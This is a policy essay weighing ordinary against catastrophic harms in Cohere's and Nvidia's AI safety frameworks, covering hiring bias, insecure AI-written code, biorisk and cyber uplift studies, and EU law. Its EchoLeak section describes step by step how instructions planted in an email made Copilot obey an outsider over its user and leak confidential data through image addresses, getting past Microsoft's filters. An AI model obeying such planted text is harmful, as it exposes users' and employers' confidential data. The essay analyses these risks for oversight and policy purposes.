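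Simple tests can miss bias, though. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took models that showed little bias when told not to discriminate and added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, despite still being told not to discriminate. Their written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the decisions, so an employer who read it wouldn't have noticed the bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without such details, so their results don't rule out the same effect in newer models.

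The direction of the bias can also depend on what the employer asks for, so a tool could favour women for interviews and then suggest lower salaries for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. But in several cases a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate even when the descriptions were identical.

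In Cohere's example, the model only summarises résumés and a manager makes the decision. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested this use and found that changing a candidate's race measurably altered the summaries from every model except Cohere's Command-R. Changing the candidate's gender made almost no difference. Cohere's Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant worked on the study, so it isn't independent evidence in Cohere's favour.

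A manager won't necessarily correct a biased tool. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw a racially biased AI's recommendations chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose equally across groups. Reviewers may do better if they spend more time and effort on the decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the more they deliberated, the fairer their lists became.

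### Insecure code

The rate of security flaws in AI-written code depends heavily on what the code is for. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) surveyed public repositories and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the Python files attributed to AI tools. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that about 44% of tasks that test security produced code with a known vulnerability. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, so it has an interest in the result. Its averages are also hard to reconcile, since it reports that 56% of all tasks passed but gives average pass rates of only 51% to 53% for small, medium and large models.

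Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six AI coding agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Most agents produced working code about 90% of the time, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. These results don't give the failure rate for ordinary code, because every task came from a place where earlier code had been vulnerable. They also don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do.

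A customer can't judge security by whether the software works. In one case, an agent wrote a file importer and tested it 33 times. The importer passed every hidden test of whether it worked but failed all four security tests, because a malicious file could exploit the way it read its input.

When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working, secure code rose from about 25% to 46%, and it wrote almost as much working code as before. Two of the other three models retested improved by more than 15 points. A supplier that looked for this problem could make real progress on it, which is a good argument for Cohere's attention to insecure code. However, most tasks still didn't produce code that was both working and secure, so the code still needs testing.

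### A leak through a workplace assistant

Business customers often worry most about their own data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files, had a flaw called EchoLeak that let an outsider steal confidential information by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in five steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request.
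2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically.
5. The request for the image carries the confidential details to the attacker.

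The employee doesn't have to click anything. The attack works because a language model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, and may treat a sentence in a document as a command. Microsoft had filters against this, but the attack got past each of them.

Researchers at the security firm Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. There is no evidence that anyone used it to steal data.

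Fixing that flaw didn't end the problem. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported an attack that needed a single click. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more that needed no clicks. Microsoft has patched all three, and the researchers who found them know of no affected customers, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

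Private deployment, one of Cohere's main selling points, wouldn't by itself prevent an attack like this. It keeps a bank's data away from Cohere, but if the bank's assistant reads emails from strangers and can load outside content, a stranger may still be able to get data out.

### Likely harms and remote ones

The simplest argument for prioritizing these harms is that a likely harm, repeated across millions of decisions, can outweigh an unlikely catastrophe when the size of each is multiplied by its probability.

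Suppose a supplier's models screen 10 million job applications a year, and bias costs one applicant in 1,000 a job. If each of those 10,000 people loses $10,000, the total is $100 million. Suppose insecure code and data leaks cost another $100 million, so ordinary harms come to $200 million a year. Finally, suppose that the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, including a value for lives lost. All these numbers are invented, as are the probabilities below:

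| Chance per year that the supplier's models cause the catastrophe | Expected catastrophic harm per year | Compared with $200 million of ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 50 times as large |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 5 times as large |
| 1 in 5,000 | $200 million | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | One-twentieth |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | One two-hundredth |

The answer depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe, the number people know least about. For a company like Cohere, one sensible person could put it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and they would reach opposite conclusions. Evidence on whether models like Cohere's help with weapons or cyberattacks can narrow the range, but Cohere offers no estimate.

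This argument also doesn't support Cohere's practice of filtering risks by likelihood first. The filter would exclude a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe, even though its expected harm in this example is five times that of all the ordinary harms combined.

Both sides of the comparison should count only the harm that the model adds. The supplier contributes less to a catastrophe if the terrorist could get equally good help from a rival's model, and the model contributes less to discrimination if human recruiters are just as biased. Based on the evidence from Gao and colleagues, replacing a typical recruiter with one of the more neutral models might even reduce discrimination. The $100 million for lost jobs also probably overstates the loss to society, because when one applicant loses a job to bias, someone else usually gets it. The applicant is still treated unfairly, but that harm is hard to measure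 in money.

A company deciding how to spend its safety budget also needs to know how much harm the spending would prevent. Suppose $1 million of testing and repairs would remove 10% of the ordinary harm, or $20 million a year, while the same money spent on safeguards against weapons would remove 1% of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the annual probability of that catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the safeguards would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. Testing and repairs would then be the better use of the money, even though the catastrophe is the larger risk. The safeguards would prevent more harm only if the probability were above 1 in 500.

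Under some realistic assumptions, a supplier should spend most of its safety budget on ordinary harms. Even then, it should have a threshold for catastrophic harms, since a threshold costs little while the supplier's models are weak.

### Can small harms become a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between the two kinds of harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. In the familiar "decisive" route, a very capable AI system causes a sudden disaster, such as a takeover. Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative, "accumulative" route, in which smaller harms, including manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations, interact and gradually weaken the institutions that help a society recover from shocks. Eventually the society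 collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

If she is right, a company can't exclude a harm from its framework just because each instance is small. A flaw in one hospital's software is an ordinary harm, but the same flaw in thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies could let one attacker disable them all at once, when people no longer trust official information about what has happened.

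Some evidence supports one part of this process. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to fill in missing code in five widely used software projects. They gave each task twice, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure answers was on average 35.4% lower when that code was insecure. In a second experiment, where the agents wrote new applications next to unrelated ones, the effect was much smaller, at 3.4%.

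When asked to review their insecure code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, so they often had the knowledge to avoid it. Telling them to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it. An agent can therefore repeat an existing mistake in new code, which the next agent may also copy.

Under Cohere's no-regression rule, total harm can still grow even if each new model is no worse than the last. At Google, for example, AI wrote about half of new code in early 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and Sun and colleagues now put the share at 75%. If the rate of flaws stays the same while the amount of AI-written code grows by half, the number of flaws from AI also grows by half, though some of these replace flaws that human programmers would have introduced. A framework that accounted for this growth would track total harm as well as the rate.

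Kasirzadeh's argument is much weaker as a guide to when a company should stop. Almost any harm could contribute a little to a social collapse, and nobody knows how much biased hiring or insecure code a society can withstand. OpenAI can treat a certain score on a virology test as a warning sign, but no comparable test measures the strength of institutions. A single supplier also controls only a small part of the total harm, so governments may be better placed to monitor it.

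Slow harms also give people time to respond. Microsoft has repeatedly patched Copilot, and the race gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 has disappeared or reversed in newer models. The evidence on hiring and code does not show that society is close to collapse, or how biased hiring could lead to collapse. It is still possible, as Kasirzadeh could reply, that people may respond too slowly, or fix one problem at a time and miss how the problems interact.

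Even in her scenario, the final shock might be a cyberattack or a pandemic, the kind of event that other developers' thresholds are meant to prevent. Accumulation is therefore a reason for a framework to cover ordinary harms in addition to catastrophic ones, rather than instead of them.

### Who bears the harm

The main reply to Cohere is that other people already have reasons to deal with ordinary harms. Discrimination and data-protection laws apply to companies that use AI, and customers who lose money from a faulty product will pay for a better one. Catastrophic harm, however, would mostly fall on people who have never dealt with the supplier. The victims of an engineered pandemic can't negotiate with an AI company, and a bank won't pay much extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists. Governments therefore sought a special promise from the developers.

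The threat of lawsuits can't fully replace that promise. A company with $10 billion in assets can't pay for $1 trillion of damage. Its shareholders wouldn't bear the other $990 billion, so even a perfect legal system would give the company too little reason to be careful. By contrast, it could easily afford to compensate 10,000 job applicants.

This reply works well for data leaks. A bank that leaks its clients' records may lose their business, so it has strong reasons to protect them even though they are outsiders. It can complain to Microsoft or switch suppliers.

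Customer pressure works less well for code. The customer bears much of the cost of a breach, but often can't tell secure code from insecure code when buying. The average pass rate in Veracode's security tests rose by only one percentage point between its first report and its 2026 report, which suggests that customers aren't putting much pressure on developers. Published security tests would help buyers compare products.

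The reply is weakest for job applicants, because they are outsiders too. The employer chooses and pays for the tool. If the tool wrongly rejects a good candidate, the employer may hire someone almost as good and never notice the mistake, while the rejected candidate bears most of the loss.

Applicants can sue, but getting help through the courts has been slow. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software for managing staff, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she allowed claims under Californian law to proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

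On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that employers made all the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

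Workday may be right, but its arguments show how hard it is for applicants to use the law. Someone who gets a rejection email usually can't tell whether software scored them, let alone how it scored other people. The supplier can blame the employer, who may in turn blame the software. Connecticut has dealt with part of this problem by barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

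Some unfair treatment may also fall outside discrimination law. Vohra and Ravikiran's models favoured whichever candidate came first in the list. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines whether models favour résumés they wrote. If an employer's tool did so, applicants who wrote their own would be at a disadvantage, but writing your own résumé isn't a protected characteristic like race or age.

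Being an outsider, then, distinguishes the victims of a catastrophe from rejected applicants less clearly than the reply assumes. A better distinction is that courts can still compensate an applicant afterwards, if the applicant can find out what happened. A supplier could make that easier by promising to record everyone its hiring tools score and to require employers to tell them. That promise would protect people whom Cohere's customers have little reason to protect, and Cohere could make it while keeping a threshold for weapons.

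## Weapons and cyberattack risks from models like Cohere's and Nvidia's

Cohere left weapons out of its framework because it considered the research on them immature. For biology, it cites a December 2024 review that some of its staff helped write. The review was a reasonable summary of a small literature. Since then, researchers have run much better trials, and there is now evidence on cyberattacks from real incidents.

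### The review Cohere cites

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) examines whether published research supports the common worry that AI makes biological attacks more likely. Three of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research lab. Two others were from the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose researchers also gave Cohere feedback on its framework.

They looked first at whether chatbots help people gather information and plan an attack, and found four studies. In the earliest, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but the study couldn't measure uplift because it had no comparison group using only the internet. The think tank RAND made that comparison with 45 participants and OpenAI with 100, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't say how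 many people took part.

Peppin and colleagues then looked at specialised biology models, which do tasks such as predicting the shape of a protein. Developers had little good data to train these models on, and users needed a lot of expertise to get useful results. The researchers knew of no case in which anyone had misused one to cause harm.

Peppin and colleagues mainly criticize the studies for looking only at access to information. A chatbot that helps someone gather information may not help with the later steps of an attack, and they knew of no experiment that linked the first kind of help to the second.

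This was a good criticism, but their own conclusion was a bit too strong. They write that the chatbots of the time did not "meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack compared with the internet. A small study that finds no significant difference may have missed one, and these studies tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation.

Cohere also used the review selectively. Peppin and colleagues warn that it "would be irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI adds to biological risk, and they want researchers to assess each new generation of models. Cohere's framework repeats their doubts about the evidence but doesn't include a plan to reassess.

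### Novices in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modeled the work of making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

A random half of the participants had only the internet. The others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Participants had a goal, a stocked laboratory and as many attempts as they could fit into 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

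| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Hong and colleagues chose in advance the outcome in the first row as their main one, and AI made no detectable difference to it. Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, and it was one of many comparisons.

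The AI group tended to get further before failing. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching others.

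The null result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI most likely multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, that range implies that about 5% to 15% would succeed with AI.

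The trial therefore supports Peppin and colleagues' view that laboratory skill is important. It also makes the most alarming claims about the models of 2025 look unlikely. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attack harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved a great deal since the trial.

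### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and about 17% with it. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

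One set was the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI later used on Astra. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. But only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so the exact scores don't mean much. Amazon's Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite scored about 30% on the same test without human help. Differences in scoring make this a rough comparison, but it suggests that a business supplier doesn't need one of the world's best models to score well on the test.

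AI didn't help on a long virology problem for which everyone had received the key research paper. Participants scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the paper already contained much of the information participants would otherwise have had to find. If so, a model helps people less when they already have the right sources.

The participants with AI used ordinary models with safeguards, and 89.6% of them gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. This doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards were easy to get around, but safeguards that worked well should have annoyed more people.

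The two trials suggest that AI greatly improves novices' answers but only modestly improves their laboratory results. Leading developers have added safeguards without waiting for more certainty. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its 2025 decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI likewise relied on indirect tests when it treated Astra as High.

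Neither decision proves that the model could have helped someone make a weapon. A company could reasonably conclude from the same results that its own models need fewer safeguards, but it has to test those models first.

### Cyberattacks with cheap open models

Evidence of cyberattack risk now comes from real attacks as well as tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers are taking software that security teams developed to test their own defences and running it with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

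The NCSC also says that the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new ability. The tools are easy to detect for now, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. Attacks have, however, become faster, cheaper and more persistent. These changes could still matter under OpenAI's "net new" test for tracking a risk, which covers scale and cost as well as ability, but the NCSC describes nothing close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

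This evidence is also very new. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more flaws than before but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

The NCSC doesn't say which open models the attackers use, so this isn't evidence that they use Cohere's or Nvidia's. But it undermines part of Cohere's reasoning. One of Cohere's tests for a risk worth its attention was whether the risk is observable, and AI-assisted hacking by strangers now meets that test. Cohere rated the risk from malware as low, but that rating covers only misuse by employees.

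How much these risks grow depends partly on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the gap by finding a closed model that performs about as well as an open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched closed models released four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

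For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company. The results are worrying mainly because of the price of a full run on the network, which was about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it resembled.

*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The leading open model by then was GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily grown since July. In another experiment, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

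OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. If open models stayed six to seven months behind closed ones, somebody would release an open model with similar abilities in March or April 2027, and its users could remove any restrictions. This forecast is crude, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat the biggest recent jumps in closed ones. But even if the forecast is wrong by several months, companies would have little time to prepare.

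### How capable Cohere's and Nvidia's models are

Those estimates are for the best open models in the world, and Cohere's aren't among them. The Decoder's *Cohere open sources its strongest model yet* reports that Command A+ scored just under 37 on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index in May 2026, about the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2025. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored about the same, and the leading closed models of March scored roughly 20 points higher. Changes to the index can make scores from different dates hard to compare, but 20 points is a large gap.

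CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out in June. That would put it ahead of Command A+, which Cohere had released a month earlier. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

This is fairly good indirect evidence that Command A+ wouldn't help a novice much with a biological weapon. Anthropic tested Claude 4.5 Haiku before release and judged its weapons risk low enough for lighter safeguards than Anthropic's larger models had. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were the best of mid-2025 and probably roughly similar to Command A+ in general ability, and they helped novices only modestly in the laboratory.

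But a general score can miss a strength in one field, as Amazon found with Nova 2.0 Lite and radiological attacks. Command A+ is also much better than its predecessor at some of the skills that AI agents need. It scored 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, a test of agents in customer support, where Command A Reasoning had scored 37%. Breaking into a network is a very different task, but it also requires a model to use tools over many steps without losing track. Cohere has since released North Mini Code, its first model designed for agentic coding.

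Neither Cohere nor Nvidia appears to have published a test of how much its current language models could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The closest test comes from Scale AI's safety training for a small Nemotron model, but it measured how often the model complied with dangerous requests, not whether its answers would be useful.

Cohere could probably defend itself by arguing that its models are too weak to help much with biological weapons, and it might be right. For now, outsiders have to infer this from tests of other companies' models. Nvidia could make a similar argument about Nemotron 3 Super, but the argument is weaker for its larger Ultra model and the planned Nemotron 4.

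### What a supplier can see and stop

Cohere's other argument is that business customers control how their staff use its models. Those controls make misuse less likely, but Cohere can't learn from them how often it happens. Anthropic banned 832 accounts that had used its models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and studied their records to work out which stages of an attack people were using AI for. It could do this because it could see how people used its models. If a bank's contractor used a private copy of Command A+ for an attack, only the bank would have a chance of noticing, and its staff might be looking for leaks of customer data instead.

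The main ways of supplying a model leave the developer with very different powers:

| How people get the model | Who can watch for misuse | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Block the user, improve the filters or withdraw the model |
| Private deployment | The customer | Rely on the customer, or end the contract if it learns of a problem |
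| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Very little, because it can't recall copies |

Cohere also sells Model Vault, a service in which it manages a dedicated environment for the customer. This might allow some monitoring if the customer agreed.

A developer that deploys a model privately at least knows who its customer is, but one that releases open weights usually doesn't know who is using them. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Some developers don't seem to try very hard to train their models to refuse in the first place. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks in its tests.

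Cohere and Nvidia have both released their main language models this way. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* describes Command A+ as the company's first model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. Anyone can also download Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Nvidia has generally allowed commercial use and modification of its open models. Ultra needs more expensive hardware because it is more than twice the size of the 218-billion-parameter Command A+, but an attacker could rent that hardware. Stricter licences wouldn't make much difference, since someone planning to break into a hospital's network is unlikely to worry about breaching one.

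AISI points out that open weights let users keep their data private, adapt the model, and know that the supplier can't change or withdraw it. The governments and infrastructure operators that Cohere wants as customers therefore have good reasons to prefer a model they control. But private deployment could give them most of these benefits without making the weights available to everyone else, so Cohere's argument about customer controls is a much better reason to sell Command A+ to a power company than to publish the model.

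### Attackers can choose a better model

Cohere could better defend publishing the weights by arguing that criminals have no reason to use Command A+. According to CAISI's assessment, they could get more help from GLM-5.2, which is also free to download, and according to SaferAI's, they wouldn't have to deal with refusals. If Cohere withdrew its model, attackers would lose almost nothing. Unlike the argument about employers, this argument also covers people who aren't Cohere's customers. It is a version of the comparison Peppin and colleagues ask for, between what a model adds and what people already have.

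I find this argument convincing for Command A+ and cyberattacks. Its main weakness is that it depends on facts that change with every release. Cohere would have to compare each new model with the best open ones available at the time, including on narrow skills where the new model might be unusually strong. If it skipped this comparison because the last model was harmless, it could miss the first release for which the argument no longer holds.

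It also can't work for whoever makes the best open model, because attackers would have a reason to choose that model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open models had trailed the leading closed ones in general ability by an average of four months. Nvidia and its partners reportedly want Nemotron 4 to challenge the top open models. If they succeed, Nvidia will determine what attackers can get for free, and it won't be able to point to a better model that someone else has already released.

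### Nvidia's biology models

Peppin and colleagues recommend paying more attention to models built specifically for biology and less to general-purpose ones. That advice helps Cohere, which mainly sells language models to businesses, but creates more work for Nvidia.

Nvidia helped the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, and several universities develop Evo 2, a model trained on DNA much as a language model is trained on text. They released it with open weights in February 2025, and Nvidia offers it through BioNeMo, its software platform for biology and drug discovery. Scientists can use it to predict which mutations are harmful or to design new genetic sequences.

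The developers left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data so that the model would perform poorly on them. For an open model, this is a better safeguard than a filter because the gap in the model's knowledge remains when someone downloads the weights. Peppin and colleagues also argue that biology models are less dangerous when they have no data on harmful organisms. But an expert with suitable data could try to fill the gap with further training, so leaving out the data mostly raises the skill and effort needed for misuse.

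Peppin and colleagues expect the risks from biology models to come mainly from governments and other sophisticated users, who already have the laboratory skills that Hong and colleagues' novice participants lacked. A trial in which novices fail to grow cells doesn't measure how much a model like Evo 2 could help an experienced virologist. To measure that, a developer would have to test the model with experts, or at least on problems that experts find hard.

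Nvidia's framework allows a molecule-discovery model to go ahead without anyone's approval. It also doesn't appear to require Nvidia to exclude dangerous viruses from the training data for the next biology model it helps build.

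## Which harms European and American law requires a framework to cover

Cohere and Nvidia could draw up their own lists of harms because the companies at Seoul never defined "severe". The European Union and California have since required some developers to have safety frameworks, so both had to decide which harms a framework should cover. The EU's rules require frameworks to cover four severe risks and tell companies to consider others, including discrimination, while California's law covers only catastrophes.

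### Four compulsory risks and a wider search

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most advanced models. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to comply. Under the final text of July 2025, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must have a framework that covers four risks:

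- CBRN: the model makes an attack much easier to carry out, or much more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on power or water systems.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

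For each of these, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It may proceed with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. These are if-then commitments, which Cohere and Nvidia both lack.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and mental health, and risks from child sexual abuse material. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic for their model.

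Suppose a developer applies this process to a model that employers use to screen résumés. Discrimination goes on the initial list because it is one of the examples. In the analysis, the developer considers three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale to the products that other companies build. Discrimination by a popular model with a consistent bias could easily have the last two. But much weaker models can be biased too, so the developer could argue that discrimination isn't specific to advanced capabilities and drop it from the list.

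If the developer keeps discrimination in its framework, it can use criteria other than capability tiers, which the Code allows for risks outside the compulsory four where tiers don't fit. For example, it could set a maximum gap in interview rates between groups. If the gap exceeded that maximum, the developer would have to hold the model back, as it would for a weapons risk.

### How discrimination lost its place

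Discrimination was compulsory in the first two drafts:

| Draft | Compulsory risks | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second | Cyber offence, CBRN, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Compulsory, but only where nobody misuses the model on purpose |
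| Third, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | On a list for "potential consideration" |
| Final, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on in the wider search |

Nvidia's four hazards are cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, and discrimination at scale. All four are among the six risks listed in the EU's first draft, some of them in the same words. Nvidia leaves out the other two, loss of control and automated AI research. It may well have taken its list from the draft, in which case putting discrimination beside weapons was less odd than it now looks. By August 2025, when the current version of Nvidia's framework took effect, the EU's drafters had made discrimination optional and kept loss of control.

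The drafters had a good reason for including discrimination at first. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a model could cause discrimination on a large scale if many organisations used it to make important decisions about people, or if developers built many products on it and passed on its biases.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made it optional for signatories to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, say that the second draft made this change, but that draft still required signatories to treat discrimination as systemic. The third draft lists 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

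*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objects in detail to the change. It quotes the drafters' explanation that the optional risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data-protection law and the rules for large online platforms. CDT researchers also gave Cohere feedback on its framework.

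CDT replies that those laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's rules on fundamental rights apply to finished systems, such as a hiring tool, not to the underlying model. The company that makes the tool usually can't retrain the model, and the third draft gave it a right to very little information about the model's training data. The platform rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A biased model could therefore reach employers without its developer having to test it for bias.

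This is CDT's best argument, because the developer is often the only company able to fix the problem. CDT's reading of the Act is less convincing. It argues that a model's reach should be enough to make a risk systemic, but the Act mentions reach only as one way for a risk to have a significant impact, and the definition first requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. CDT also cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African American English, which is some evidence of a link between capability and bias. But in the more recent hiring tests, most newer models favoured Black candidates or showed no clear gap.

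Civil society groups also objected, warning in a joint letter that CDT (2025) published that the change would make the Code unfit as a model for later technical standards. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the AI Act's lead negotiators objected too, in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner. They argued that these risks can arise simply because so many people use a model.

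Hugging Face objected to the third draft from the opposite side. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) accepts cyber offence as a concrete, measurable risk, but says small and open developers have no scientifically accepted way to assess the other three. On biology, it quotes the same review that Cohere cites. It calls loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" and suggests making all three optional until the next review.

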